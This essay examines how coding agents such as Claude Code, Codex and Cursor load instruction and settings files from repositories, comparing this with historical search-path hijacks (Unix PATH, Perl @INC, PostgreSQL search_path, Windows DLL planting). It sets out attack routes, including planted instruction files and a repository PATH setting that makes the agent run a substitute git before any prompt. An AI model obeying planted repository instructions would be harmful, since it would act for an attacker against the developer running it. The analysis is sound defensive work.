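# Instruction Precedence and Hijacking When Coding Agents Read Configuration Files from Repositories

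## How coding agents find and rank the files that instruct them

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A developer sets a goal, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent searches the code, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at the result and repeats the cycle. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program that carries out the model's actions and feeds the results back. Well-known coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the agent in the Cursor editor, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and Google's Gemini CLI.

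Coding agents load files from a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, before the developer has typed a request. Whoever wrote those files can steer the agent. Older software has had the same problem for decades. Windows looks for code libraries in a fixed sequence of folders, editors read settings from the folder a user opens, Git reads configuration from each repository, and package managers look up names in more than one registry. The sequence of places a program looks is called its search order, and the program usually stops at the first match. Precedence determines which source applies when several set the same thing. An attacker who understands both can plant a file, which means putting it where a program will find it and use it as if the program's owner had supplied it.

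### What an agent loads

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that a new Claude Code session starts with an empty context window (the text the model can process at one time). Anything the agent needs at the start therefore has to come from files, which hold five kinds of material.

| Material | What it is | What acts on it | When, in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Guidance in plain text, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md | The model | At session start, or when the model reads files in a subfolder that has one |
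| Skill | A named folder of instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts | The model | When the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant |
| Settings file | Structured values: which model to use, which commands need permission, environment variables | The program | At session start, and mostly again whenever the file changes |
| Hook | A command inside a settings file | The program | At a set moment, such as after each edit |
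| MCP server definition | An entry for a program or remote service that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol | The program connects, then the model calls the tools | At startup |

Claude Code passes the contents of CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, after the system prompt (the vendor's own standing instructions). Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will follow these contents strictly, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. If two files give different guidance, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Settings, by contrast, are enforced by Claude Code itself, whatever the model decides. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to put bans on commands or file paths in managed settings, and code style and reminders about data handling in a managed CLAUDE.md. For anything that has to happen before every commit, it recommends writing a hook.

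An attacker can use a sentence in an instruction file to request anything the agent's tools can do, but the attack works only if the model follows the request. A hostile value in a settings file can do only what that setting does, but its effect does not depend on the model. Better model training can therefore help against hostile instructions, but not much against hostile settings, because the program may act on those before the model produces any output.

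Instructions and other configuration overlap in places. A skill is text but may include scripts that the agent runs. Administrators can put instruction text in a managed settings file, and a setting can make Claude Code skip particular instruction files, though never the managed one. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files, up to four hops deep. When a project's file imports something from outside the working directory, Claude Code first lists the files and asks the user to approve them. Anthropic added this step to protect users from what other people commit to a shared project.

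### Where Claude Code looks for text

Claude Code sorts its files by scope, the level at which a file applies. An administrator controls the managed scope. The user scope covers one person across all projects, and the project scope covers one repository. A project folder can also hold a local file, which belongs to one person who keeps it out of the shared history.

At launch, the program loads the managed CLAUDE.md first, then the one in the user's home folder, then the project's. It looks for project files in the folder where the user started it and in every directory above, up to the filesystem root. It joins these files in order from the root down, so the model reads the nearest file last. Within each directory, CLAUDE.local.md comes after CLAUDE.md. Files in subfolders of the starting folder load only when the model reads something in those subfolders. The .claude/rules folder holds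 more instruction files, and a rule there can include a path pattern so that it loads only when the model reads a matching file.

A program can combine sources either by overriding, where one value replaces another, or by merging, where it keeps them all. Claude Code merges its instruction files.

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its list of locations for instruction files with the sentence "More specific locations take precedence over broader ones." By June, it had replaced that sentence with a plain description of the load order. The newer wording seems more accurate, because a program can guarantee the order in which it loads instructions, but only the model can give one instruction precedence over another. In one place, however, Anthropic still writes that Claude Code loads a user's personal rules before the project's rules, "giving project rules higher priority". Experiments are needed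 to determine whether models favour what they read last.

### AGENTS.md and the other products

Several products began with their own file names: .cursorrules for Cursor, copilot-instructions.md for Copilot, and GEMINI.md for Gemini CLI. AGENTS.md is an attempt to give them all a single file name. By convention, the nearest AGENTS.md takes precedence over those further up the directory tree, and the user's request in the chat overrides every file. Augment Code, a vendor of coding tools, quotes both rules in a comparison of the formats.

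The convention defines which instructions should take precedence but leaves the implementation to each product, and products differ. Augment Code observes that Claude Code's merging contradicts the idea that a nearer file overrides a farther one, because the model still receives a root instruction in full when a nested file contradicts it. Zed, a code editor, reads only one project instruction file. It checks nine names in a fixed order, starting with .rules and .cursorrules and ending with AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, and reads the first one it finds. If a project adopts AGENTS.md but keeps its old .cursorrules, Zed's model therefore receives only the old file.

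According to *AGENTS.md Discovery* (2025), a page of the Codex documentation, Codex looks for the user's own guidance in the user's Codex folder. It checks AGENTS.override.md first, then AGENTS.md, and uses only the first one that isn't empty. Codex ignores other file names unless someone has told it to use them.

*A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali et al., 2026) describes four kinds of Cursor rule. Project rules are stored in the .cursor/rules folder and have metadata that determines when and to which paths they apply. User rules belong to one person's editor, and team rules belong to a group on an enterprise plan. The fourth kind is AGENTS.md, which doesn't have Cursor's metadata. Cursor places rules at the start of the model's context. Cursor declared the original .cursorrules file a legacy format in February 2025 but still reads it.

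Copilot's coding agent accepts instruction files named for other products. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) lists an AGENTS.md at the root, nested ones for parts of the project, two GitHub formats under the .github folder, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. The announcement gives no order of precedence. A file written for Claude Code or Gemini CLI can therefore instruct Copilot too, and a maintainer who wants to know what agents read in a repository has to check many file names. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists the rule folders of Windsurf, Trae, Qoder and Kiro.

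Until September 2026, Claude Code was the main coding agent that did not support AGENTS.md, and a project that wanted both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md had to import one file into the other or link them. DylanLIiii, one of the users who asked for a change, complained in *Feature Request* that Codex, Amp, Cursor and others were settling on AGENTS.md while CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one product. On 18 September, in version 2.1.277, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md in projects with no CLAUDE.md, according to the changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic extended this to sessions that reach the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and to users who had switched telemetry off. A CLAUDE.local.md also stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md by default, but a setting makes it read both, according to Sarajčić (2026) in *I don't want AGENTS.md*.

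The change had a security side effect. In a project with no CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md that Claude Code had ignored became part of the model's instructions when the user updated the program, even if the repository hadn't changed. Sarajčić argues that one shared file can't suit every agent, because a reviewing agent that reads the builder's instructions inherits the builder's framing. Sarajčić recommends giving each role its own instructions and putting rules that must hold for every role into mechanisms that can enforce them.

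### Whose setting counts

For settings files the program needs a definite answer, and Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives one. When several sources set the same key, Claude Code takes the value from the highest of these levels:

1. managed settings, which an organisation deploys
2. settings that the user passes on the command line for one session
3. the project local file, one person's settings for one project
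4. the shared project file, which the team commits to the repository
5. the user file, one person's settings for every project

The repository's value therefore overrides the user's own. Anthropic's example is the short tips that Claude Code shows while it works. If a user turns them off in the user file but the team's shared file turns them on, the user sees tips in that project. A user who notices this can turn them off again in the project local file, which ranks one level above the shared file. If the organisation's managed settings turn the tips on, the user's own settings cannot turn them off.

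Claude Code merges most lists across scopes instead of letting one file's list replace another's. Permission rules can allow an action without asking, ask the user first, or deny it. Claude Code combines the allow rules from all scopes, so each file can add entries without removing another's, unless an administrator restricts the session to managed rules. An allow rule in a user's local file doesn't cancel an ask rule from the project or the administrator. A few lists still override each other because merging them would make no sense, such as the chain of fallback models, whose order matters.

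Claude Code applies a repository's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules and most environment variables only after the user answers a prompt asking whether to trust the folder's contents. It treats the rules differently because, once they are merged, a stray allow rule is a risk, while a stray deny rule is only a nuisance.

Anthropic has also exempted some keys from the order of precedence. A project's settings can't put a session into the mode that bypasses permission checks, though they could before version 2.1.257. Anthropic records that since 24 September 2026 Claude Code has ignored project variables that switch on the export of telemetry or choose where it goes. A release soon afterwards stopped project settings from widening or turning off a sandbox that an administrator requires. For a few restrictive keys, a project's setting overrides those at higher levels.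 For example, if a project turns off connectors to claude.ai, they stay off whatever a higher level sets. Anthropic has also loosened a restriction. In April 2026 it didn't let the shared project file choose where Claude Code stores its notes between sessions, saying that a shared project could redirect those writes to sensitive locations. By June, Claude Code accepted the value once the user had trusted the folder.

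Where a session runs also affects which files the agent reads. An ordinary cloud session with one repository works on a fresh clone on another machine. According to Anthropic, it reads the shared project file from that clone but neither of the user's own files, which remain on the user's machine. The user therefore cannot use the project local file to override the repository's instructions.

### A small example

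Suppose Ana clones a repository and starts Claude Code at its root. She prefers one Anthropic model, Opus, but the maintainers have chosen another, Sonnet.

| File | Author | Content | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in Ana's home folder | Ana | Indent with four spaces | The model reads it first |
| CLAUDE.md at the repository root | The maintainers | Indent with two spaces, run the tests before each commit | The model reads it after Ana's |
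| CLAUDE.md in the payments folder | A contributor to that folder | Indent with tabs | The model reads it once it opens a file in that folder |
| User settings file | Ana | Use Opus, allow the lint command | Sonnet replaces Opus, her allow rule stays |
| Shared project settings file | The maintainers | Use Sonnet, allow the test command, ask before a push, run a formatter after each edit | Sonnet and the ask rule apply, and the allow rule and the hook follow once Ana trusts the folder |

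When the agent edits the payments code, its context contains three instructions about indentation. Under the AGENTS.md convention, it should use tabs unless Ana asked for something else in the chat. Claude Code may well use tabs too, but no rule in the program requires it. The formatter may determine the indentation anyway, since the hook runs after each edit regardless of what the model chose.

The settings are less ambiguous. The maintainers chose the model, the hook, the ask rule and one of the two allow rules, and Ana added the other. Claude Code's startup header names the file that set the model. For most other keys, Ana would have to check the files herself, because the status screen lists the files that Claude Code loaded but not which values came from each.

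All of this applies whether the maintainers are Ana's colleagues or strangers, because Claude Code mostly infers who wrote a file from its location. Its one check that comes closer to authorship is whether Git tracks the project local file. Allow rules in that file normally apply without the trust step because the file is the user's own. If Git tracks the file, it came or could have come with the repository, so the trust step applies.

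### How common the files are

Studies published in 2026 show that instruction files are widely used, though none of the figures below gives the share of all repositories that have one. Sun and colleagues collected 12,110 .cursorrules files, dated April 2024 to September 2025, from 11,427 public GitHub repositories. Most of the repositories were small projects; 68.5% had only one contributor, and the median had 29 commits. Developers never changed 67.3% of the files after creating them, and 95.8% of the files had only one person working on them. Cursor was already retiring the format, so the results probably reflect early hobby use more than company use.

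Large projects use instruction files too. In January 2026 dos Santos and colleagues searched GitHub for applications with an instruction file at the root and took the 100 with the most stars, including n8n, LangChain and Vercel's AI toolkit. Sixty-one of the files were CLAUDE.md and 39 were AGENTS.md. The researchers also found 383 pull requests (proposed changes that a project reviews before accepting) that changed these files. After excluding conversations with bots and requests without relevant discussion, they had 17 left. People may well have read the other changes and found nothing to discuss, but so little discussion isn't evidence of close scrutiny, even though every later session will load these files.

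Cai and colleagues collected 325 rule files from 83 open-source projects and found 7,310 separate rules, about 22 per file. They also cite work by Galster and colleagues, who identified eight ways to configure an agent from a repository and found that plain instruction files were the most common, while fewer than 20% of projects used the more advanced mechanisms. Settings and hooks remain a concern even though they are less common, because an agent that supports a settings file will look for it in every repository, including many whose owners have never heard of the feature.

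### Specificity and authority

Letting the nearer file win is sensible when the same person, or people who trust one another, write the files at every level. Whoever wrote the instructions for the payments folder probably knows more about the payments code than the author of a general file, so their instructions are probably more relevant to it. But that doesn't give them the authority to decide what happens on Ana's machine. A stranger whose repository she cloned a minute ago could have written the nearest file.

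Claude Code ranks settings by both authority and specificity. Managed settings apply most broadly, but they rank highest because of who controls them. Below them, narrower files override wider ones, so a repository's settings override the user's. Claude Code won't accept certain keys from a repository because Anthropic decided that specificity wasn't enough to justify letting the repository set them. Older systems also had to decide whether the most specific source should have authority, often after attackers had found that no such limit existed.

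## Search paths that include a place others can write to

In 1979 the Unix shell, the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs, looked for a command in the user's current folder before the system's own folders. Similarly, the nearest AGENTS.md is supposed to take precedence today. Searching the nearest location first is convenient, but it is unsafe when others can write there. Language and database developers were still removing such locations from their default search paths in 2022.

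### How a shell finds a command

The shell relies on PATH, an environment variable (a named value that a program passes to the programs it starts). PATH contains a list of folders separated by colons. The Open Group (2004), which publishes the Unix standard, defines the lookup roughly like this:

1. If the command contains a slash, the shell treats it as the location of a file and doesn't search at all.
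2. Otherwise the shell goes to the first folder in PATH and looks for a file with that name that the user is allowed to execute.
3. If it finds one, it runs it and stops looking. If not, it tries the next folder.
4. If it reaches the end of the list, it reports that it can't find the command.

The list can include the current directory, the folder the user is in at that moment. Unix users write it as a dot. An empty entry means the same thing, so a stray colon at either end of PATH also adds the current directory.

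These steps don't depend on who wrote the file. Suppose the dot comes first in the search path, and a stranger has left a program in a shared folder and named it ls, like the command that lists files. A user who enters that folder and types ls runs the stranger's program with the user's full permissions.

According to Cox (2021), in *Command PATH security in Go*, the 1979 default put the dot first. MS-DOS and then Windows built the same order into the system, so Windows searches the current directory first whatever its PATH contains, and it has had similar trouble with code libraries. Cox credits the classic warning to F. T. Grampp and R. H. Morris, who published "UNIX Operating System Security" in a Bell Laboratories journal in October 1984. They described the planted ls and a worse variant, in which the attacker persuades an administrator to run ls in the attacker's folder as root, the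 account with unlimited permissions. The attacker can then run anything on the machine. Spencer (1987), in *Security-induced RISK*, recommended the paper to readers outside the Unix world as the product of practical experience.

### First, last or not at all

Unix administrators knew about the problem before 1984, and their first remedy was to move the current directory (`.`) later in the search path. SomeoneOnUUCP (1981) passed on a warning from UCLA about searching the current directory first, and mentioned that Duke had moved it to the end of its default PATH about two weeks earlier.

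Other sites deliberately kept the current directory, written as a dot, first in the search path. bormanp (1983) explained in *Security and $PATH* that the system at St. Olaf College had 3,000 student users, most of them new. A student who wrote an assignment called "mail" and typed its name expected to run the assignment and couldn't understand why the system's mail program appeared instead. The staff put the dot last only for the superuser account. MIT's default path for new accounts still had the dot first in 1989. In *security hole in athena default $path*, sctse (1989) complained about the hole, which was already well known.

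Moving the dot to the end of the search path stops a planted ls, because the shell finds the real one first, but it doesn't stop a planted program whose name isn't in the system folders. *To Dot or Not To Dot* (Mitchell, 2005) gives the example of a planted program called sl, which runs when someone mistypes ls. A contributor to a 1990 discussion, *in $path*, pointed out that the attacker doesn't need a typing error, since administrators very often try to run programs that aren't in root's search path.

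Mitchell nevertheless considered putting the dot last a reasonable compromise for a careful ordinary user, because without it people have to type "./" before the names of their own programs. Oracle's *System Administration Guide* also recommended putting the dot last. In 2021, Cox wrote that essentially all modern Unix distributions leave it out of a new user's PATH altogether.

### Resetting the list when privilege changes

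Removing the dot from the default PATH protects users from strangers, but users can still change their own PATH. This matters when a program has more permissions than the person who started it. A setuid program, for example, runs with the permissions of the file's owner, often root. If it inherits the user's PATH and starts a second program by its bare name, the user can choose which program runs with the owner's permissions.

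James Allen Reeds of Bell Labs argued in a 1984 report, "/bin/sh: The Biggest Unix Security Loophole" (quoted in Openwall, 2025), that setuid programs should never run a program whose name doesn't begin with a slash. He also said they should avoid four library routines that either search PATH or start a shell. The rule works where programmers follow it, but one forgotten call is enough to break it.

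Sudo, a tool that lets authorised users run commands as an administrator, can set a safe search path so that individual programs don't have to. When an administrator sets the option secure_path, sudo replaces the user's PATH with a fixed list of directories. According to sudo's manual, this helps protect scripts that run other commands without first setting a safe PATH. Such a script then finds the system's copy of a command even if it calls the command by its bare name.

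The option is off by default in sudo, but distributors can turn it on. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, had compiled it in, which led a puzzled user to file a bug report after adding a folder of scripts to PATH and getting "command not found" from sudo. This is a typical drawback of the defence, because a fixed list excludes folders that the machine's owner added for good reasons as well as an attacker's.

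### Perl: last place wasn't safe enough

Programming languages also search for code. Perl looks for modules (reusable pieces of code) in a list of directories called @INC. Until 2017, the last entry was the current directory, which was a risk even in that position.

Optional modules caused the trouble. Many programs try to load a module that would be useful and carry on without it if it's missing. Storable, a module that comes with Perl, tries to load a logging module this way. If the logging module isn't installed, Perl searches every system folder and then the current directory. If the user is in a folder where others can write, such as the one for temporary files, an attacker can supply the missing module even if the user makes no typing error.

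Lightsey (2016), in *Flaws in Perl code due to unsafe module load path*, reported this to the Perl and Debian security teams, and it became CVE-2016-1238. The most severe example was apt-get, Debian's package installer, which administrators run as root. Lightsey asked who should fix the problem. Perl could drop the dot, the modules that load optional code could ignore it, each script could remove it, or users could avoid running Perl in folders where others can write.

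The developers disagreed at length. One argued that modules should not change a list that belongs to the whole program, and that each script should remove the dot in its first lines. Lightsey replied that it was much simpler to change two modules than 124 scripts. Another developer suggested a command-line switch for running programs without the dot, but disliked making security opt-in.

The Perl developers eventually made Perl's own tools and modules in the existing 5.24 series ignore the dot when loading optional code. According to the notes for version 5.24.1, they couldn't make the same change to the module called base without difficulties, because it treats every name it receives as optional. They released a fix for base in July 2017. In version 5.26, released in May 2017, they removed the dot from @INC.

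Rinaldo (2016), in *How removing . from @INC is about to break CPAN*, warned that the removal would stop many packages on CPAN, Perl's public archive, from installing, because their installation scripts loaded a helper from the package's own folder. *Trials and troubles with changing @INC* (2017) reports that test suites did the same. Outside CPAN, the code generator SWIG failed to build with the new Perl, according to a GNU bug log.

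So the developers added an environment variable, PERL_USE_UNSAFE_INC, that puts the dot back. The standard installation and test tools set it automatically, which kept most old packages installable. *in @INC prose for perl5.26 perldelta* (Fredric, 2017), a draft of the release notes, calls the variable a "temporary crutch" and notes that a package can pass all its tests with it set and then fail when someone uses the package without it. The draft tells package authors to write a full path or, if they want a file from the current directory, to put "./" in front of its name. Perl's *@INC* documentation still advises against restoring the dot.

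### Python and Go

Python is more exposed than Perl was because it puts the extra folder at the front of its module search path. When a user runs a script, that folder is the one containing the script. When a user runs a module by name or types code directly, it is the current directory. A planted file can therefore replace a module from Python's standard library, even if the program never looks for an optional module. Python 3.11, released in October 2022, added a command-line option, -P, and an environment variable, PYTHONSAFEPATH, that leave this folder out. Both are off by default, so they protect only people who know about them and turn them on. Changing the default could break the many Python scripts that import other files from their own folder.

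The Go developers intend that go get, the command that downloads packages, never runs downloaded code. In January 2021 they fixed a PATH problem that let it do so on Windows. If a package includes C code, go get starts a helper program called cgo in the folder with the package's source. The go command started cgo by its full path, so an attacker couldn't replace it, but cgo then looked for the C compiler by its bare name. Windows searches the current directory first, which was now the downloaded package's folder. If the package contained a program with the compiler's name, cgo would run it.

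Cox describes two possible mistakes behind the bug. The first is searching for the compiler from inside an untrusted folder, which the go command should avoid by finding the compiler beforehand and giving cgo its full path. The second is accepting any program from the current directory, since a user who types a command may want a local program but is unlikely to want one run as the subprocess of a subprocess. The Go team decided that both were mistakes and fixed both.

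The team published execabs, a stricter replacement for the standard package that starts commands, for use in other people's programs. If the old lookup would have picked a program from the current directory, execabs returns an error that names the file. The error is there because silently skipping to the next directory would have made programs that depended on the old behaviour fail without explanation.

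Go left the standard package alone at first because nobody knew how many Windows programs relied on it, so each project had to protect itself. PentesterLab's *Mitigating Risks of Command Execution in Compromised Directories* recounts that the bug tracker git-bug received its own CVE and switched to execabs. The makers of GitHub's command-line tool wrote another replacement, *safeexec*. In 2022, Go 1.19 made the error the default. Go's *os/exec* change notes that code that needs the old behaviour requires a couple of extra lines.

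In Go's proposal discussion, one user objected to treating every executable in the current directory as malicious, because some tools deliberately put one there and set up the environment so that it would run. The objection is partly fair, but this user knew about the arrangement and could add the extra lines, while someone who downloads a package with a planted compiler doesn't know that there is anything to switch off.

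### PostgreSQL: a shared schema on the search path

PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, looks up names in much the same way. Its tables and functions belong to schemas, which are like folders inside a database. When a query uses an unqualified name, meaning one without the schema in front, PostgreSQL searches the schemas listed in a setting called search_path. By default, these are a schema with the user's own name and then one called public. Before version 15, unless an administrator had changed the permissions, anyone who could connect to a database could also create tables and functions in public, much as any user can write to the shared folder for temporary files.

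PostgreSQL keeps its built-in functions in a schema called pg_catalog, which it searches first unless the user has put it elsewhere in the search path. This order seemed to guarantee that PostgreSQL would call the built-in function even if an attacker created one with the same name in the public schema.

PostgreSQL's *A Guide to CVE-2018-1058* explains why that was wrong, using the example of two users, Alice and Bob, who share a database. Their application calls the built-in function `lower` to convert names to lowercase. The function takes `text`, but the names are stored as `varchar`, so PostgreSQL normally converts them. Alice then creates a function called `lower` in the `public` schema that accepts `varchar`. When several functions share a name, PostgreSQL calls the one whose argument types match best, which is now Alice's. The next time Bob runs the query, he runs Alice's code with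 his permissions. If Bob is a superuser, Alice's function can make her one too.

In this case the search order was correct, but PostgreSQL still chose the attacker's function because closeness of match takes precedence over search order. The planted function was a more specific match for the call, and PostgreSQL used it regardless of who had written it.

PostgreSQL's *CVE-2018-1058* (2018) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10, and the project released updates for all five supported versions on 1 March 2018. Most of the release was documentation. PostgreSQL's *Document security implications of search_path* describes two main defences and presents either one as sufficient. An application can empty its search path at the start of each session, or the database's administrator can withdraw the general right to create objects in the `public` schema. Naming the schema explicitly in every query also works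 if this includes calls to built-in functions.

Withdrawing the right stops ordinary users from creating tables in public, which may interrupt an application that updates its own database structure. An administrator should still check public for functions that someone planted earlier. An administrator can instead remove public from each user's search path, but the guide recommends withdrawing the right in databases where some users have permission to change other people's paths.

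PostgreSQL's developers changed their own backup program to put the schema name on everything it creates, according to the commit message, so older versions of the restore program reject the new backup files. In August 2020 they fixed two more search-path flaws they had missed in PostgreSQL's own code, one in replication between databases and one in the installation of extensions.

A user on the mailing list asked whether the 2018 advice was only a mitigation and whether a real fix would follow. In *About CVE-2018-1058*, Cross replied that many vulnerabilities are mitigated rather than fixed, and that the guidelines were sufficient because they were effective. That was true for databases whose administrators had followed them. PostgreSQL 15, released in October 2022, applied the guide's advice to new databases, where ordinary users can no longer create objects in the public schema.

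### Advice and defaults

Four of these projects offered people a way to protect themselves, and three of them later changed what happens to people who do nothing.

| System | What people could opt into | New default | Who remained exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perl | Removing the dot in each script, or a strict mode that ignores it | 5.26, 2017 | Users of older versions, and anyone who sets the escape-hatch variable |
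| Go | execabs, 2021 | 1.19, 2022 | Programs that nobody rebuilt, and those that override the error |
| PostgreSQL | Withdrawing the right to create in public, or fixing the search path, 2018 | 15, 2022 | Databases carried over from older versions |
| Python | Safe path, 3.11, 2022 | None in 3.11 | Everyone who doesn't ask for it |

The two projects didn't publish what share of PostgreSQL administrators followed the advice between 2018 and 2022, or how many Go programs switched to execabs. The case for changing the default is that opt-in advice requires every administrator or programmer to hear of the problem, recognise that it applies to them and make no mistakes. PostgreSQL's developers, who had written the advice, missed two places in their own code. After the default changes, only people whose software breaks have to act, and they get an error message.

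However, upgrading to PostgreSQL 15 or restoring a backup preserves the old permissions on the `public` schema, so a database from 2016 can still let every user write to it. The 2018 advice therefore still matters for older databases.

Taking the writable place off the list, or making it unwritable as PostgreSQL did, has the best record. It works for misspelt names, optional modules and functions with a closer match. Moving the place to the end of the list works only when a trusted source has the name and the first match wins. Administrators knew by 1990 that these conditions often weren't met, and Perl's experience confirmed it on a much larger scale.

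Full paths and qualified names are precise and still let people use local files, but each one protects only a single call. Go's cgo is probably the best example, because the go command called cgo by its full path and the attack succeeded one step later. This approach makes most sense for a program's own fixed calls, where one team controls the code and can check all of it.

### A repository that sets the PATH

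Coding agents brought the problem back in a form that removing the dot from PATH doesn't solve. A repository's settings file for Claude Code can set environment variables for the session and for the programs Claude Code starts. PATH is an environment variable, and *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, August 2026) tested what happens when a repository sets it.

When Claude Code starts, it runs Git, the program that tracks a project's history, to collect some of the information it needs about a repository. It does this without waiting for the model. In Datadog's test, the repository's settings put one of its own folders ahead of the system's folders in the search path, and Claude Code ran a program named git from that folder. The user had accepted the trust prompt for the repository but hadn't typed a request, the model hadn't produced any output, and nobody had approved a shell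 command. The substitute could also pass each call on to the real Git, so that the session continued normally.

Datadog had looked for a route that didn't involve hooks, because developers were already watching for those and Codex now asks users to approve each one. A reviewer who searched the repository for hooks and skills would have found nothing. The post mentions no fix from Anthropic. It advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

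In the 1984 attack, the victim's own PATH included a directory the attacker could write to. Here the attacker supplied a different PATH, and the victim's own may have been safe. This is closer to the setuid problem, in which a less trusted user chooses the list of directories that a more trusted program searches. The repository corresponds to that user, and Claude Code, which runs with all of the developer's permissions, corresponds to the program.

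Datadog argues that if Claude Code used a denylist to refuse PATH and other dangerous variables from a repository, the list would always be incomplete. Bash, Node.js and Python each read variables of their own that can cause them to load extra code, and any other program can do the same with a variable nobody else has heard of. Whoever wrote the list would have to know every program that might run in any project, including ones that don't exist yet. The list could also go out of date quickly. In 2015, for example, nobody could have included PERL_USE_UNSAFE_INC, which changes where Perl looks for code. In September, Claude Code began to ignore a repository's telemetry variables, but this protected users only from those variables.

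Sudo's manual also states that it isn't possible to block all potentially dangerous environment variables. By default, sudo therefore starts a command with a new, minimal environment and adds only the variables that the administrator's policy permits. Sudo can instead pass on everything except a list of forbidden variables, but the manual encourages administrators to keep the default.

An agent could use the same approach for a repository's variables, although it would be more awkward than for sudo. Projects have legitimate reasons to set variables, including PATH, because many keep their own build tools in a local folder. If the list of permitted variables included PATH, Datadog's route would still work, but leaving PATH out would break some projects.

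Claude Code has a simpler option for its own Git calls, because the project has no good reason to choose which Git the agent uses for startup work. Claude Code could find Git before it applies the repository's settings and then use the full path, which is essentially what the Go team did with the C compiler. That wouldn't protect commands the agent runs later as part of its task if they still used the project's PATH. It also wouldn't control what the genuine Git does next, since Git reads configuration from the repository that can name other programs to run.

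## Windows library loading and the Downloads folder

Windows programs take much of their code, such as the code for standard dialog boxes, from dynamic-link libraries (DLLs), which several programs can share. If a program requests a library by name instead of by full path, Windows searches a list of folders for it, much as a Unix shell searches PATH for a command. An attacker who can write to one of those folders can plant a library there, and Windows runs part of a library's code as soon as a program loads it.

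### The order of the search

Windows starts with a few checks that come before any search of ordinary folders. Microsoft's *Dynamic-link library search order* explains that Windows reuses a library of the same name if one is already in memory, and that it always uses its own copy of certain "known DLLs". For other libraries, it searches these places on behalf of an ordinary desktop program:

1. the folder that contains the program
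2. the system folder
3. an older system folder for 16-bit code
4. the Windows folder
5. the current folder
6. the folders in PATH

Windows used to search the current folder second, before the system folders, so a library planted there could load in place of many of Windows' own. The SafeDllSearchMode setting moves the current folder to fifth. According to Microsoft's *Dynamic-Link Library Security*, this setting has been on by default since Windows XP Service Pack 2, released in 2004.

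The change has the same limit as putting the dot last in a Unix PATH. If a program tries to load a library that isn't in any of the first four folders, Windows still searches the current folder and loads a library with that name if it finds one. Programs often try to load missing libraries. Microsoft's *Triaging a DLL planting vulnerability* (2018) attributes this to optional components and to developers sometimes failing to allow for differences in the files that come with each edition of Windows.

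Loading a library by its full path avoids the search, but only for that library. If it depends on other libraries, Windows still searches for those by name alone. Go's developers had a similar problem with cgo.

### Safari and Internet Explorer, 2008

In December 2006, the security researcher Aviv Raff showed that Internet Explorer 7 searched for several libraries on the user's desktop, among other places. The O'Reilly book chapter *Blended Attacks* explains that this seemed unimportant because an attacker who could already write files to someone's desktop had simpler ways to take over the machine.

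In May 2008, Nitesh Dhanjani found that Apple's Safari browser saved files of types it didn't recognise without asking. The files went to the desktop on Windows and to the Downloads folder on Mac OS X. Apple told Dhanjani that it was "not treating this as a security issue", as HITB's *Apple dismisses Safari vulnerability* reported, and offered to file a request for a preference that would make Safari ask first. Apple reasoned that Safari gave an attacker no reliable way to run the file.

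Raff then combined the two. A web page could make Safari save a library to the desktop, and Internet Explorer would load that library the next time it started. The page could also make Safari start Internet Explorer, so the victim only had to visit the page.

Microsoft (2008) published an advisory on 30 May and called the combination a "blended threat". A Microsoft spokesman, quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *XP Vista Vulnerability Triggered by Safari Browser* (2008), wrote that the advisory did not refer to a vulnerability in Safari or Windows. SensePost objected in *Carpet Bombing and eating Crow…* that Microsoft was making the problem look like Apple's mistake, although Raff's 2006 finding was purely a flaw in the library search order.

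Apple fixed Safari for Windows in June 2008, after what SC Media's *Apple addresses carpet bomb Safari for Windows threat* describes as a change of mind. In April 2009, more than two years after Raff's demonstration, Microsoft released separate updates for Internet Explorer and SearchPath, a Windows function that programs use to find files. Microsoft's *MS09-014* (2009) rates the Internet Explorer update only "Moderate" because Apple had already stopped the silent downloads.

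Apple's change didn't extend to Safari on the Mac, which still saved files without asking in 2010, according to Dark Reading's *Google Chrome also prone to similar attacks*. This mattered less at the time because nobody had shown a Mac program that would load something dangerous from the Downloads folder.

### Documents on a stranger's network share, 2010

Developers had understood planted libraries for years, but mostly thought of them as a local problem with a low impact. That changed in August 2010, when researchers published a way to carry out the attack from a distance. Microsoft's *More information about the DLL Preloading remote attack vector* (2010) and its later triage post together give the steps:

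1. The attacker puts a document and a malicious library in the same folder on a network share.
2. The victim opens the document, and its folder becomes the current folder of the program that opens it.
3. The program asks for a library by its bare name, and Windows doesn't find it in the earlier folders.
4. Windows loads the attacker's copy from the share, and the code runs with the victim's permissions.

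The document can be harmless. A user who was careful about programs but trusted documents would have had no reason to hesitate before opening it.

Microsoft (2010) issued a security advisory on 23 August. A day later, US-CERT's *Microsoft Releases Security Advisory* (2010) warned of reports of public exploit code, and Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases 'Fix it' Help for DLL Security Flaw* (2010) reported that potentially hundreds of applications were affected. Microsoft pointed out, however, that the attack was less automatic than the 2008 one because the victim had to browse to the share and double-click a file.

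Microsoft decided against the obvious fix of removing the current folder from the search, because some applications were designed to load libraries from there and would break. Instead, it offered administrators an optional tool controlled by a Windows registry value. Administrators could block loading from the current folder when it was on a web-based share, block loading from it when it was on any network folder, or remove it from the search altogether. They could apply the setting to the whole system or to a single program.

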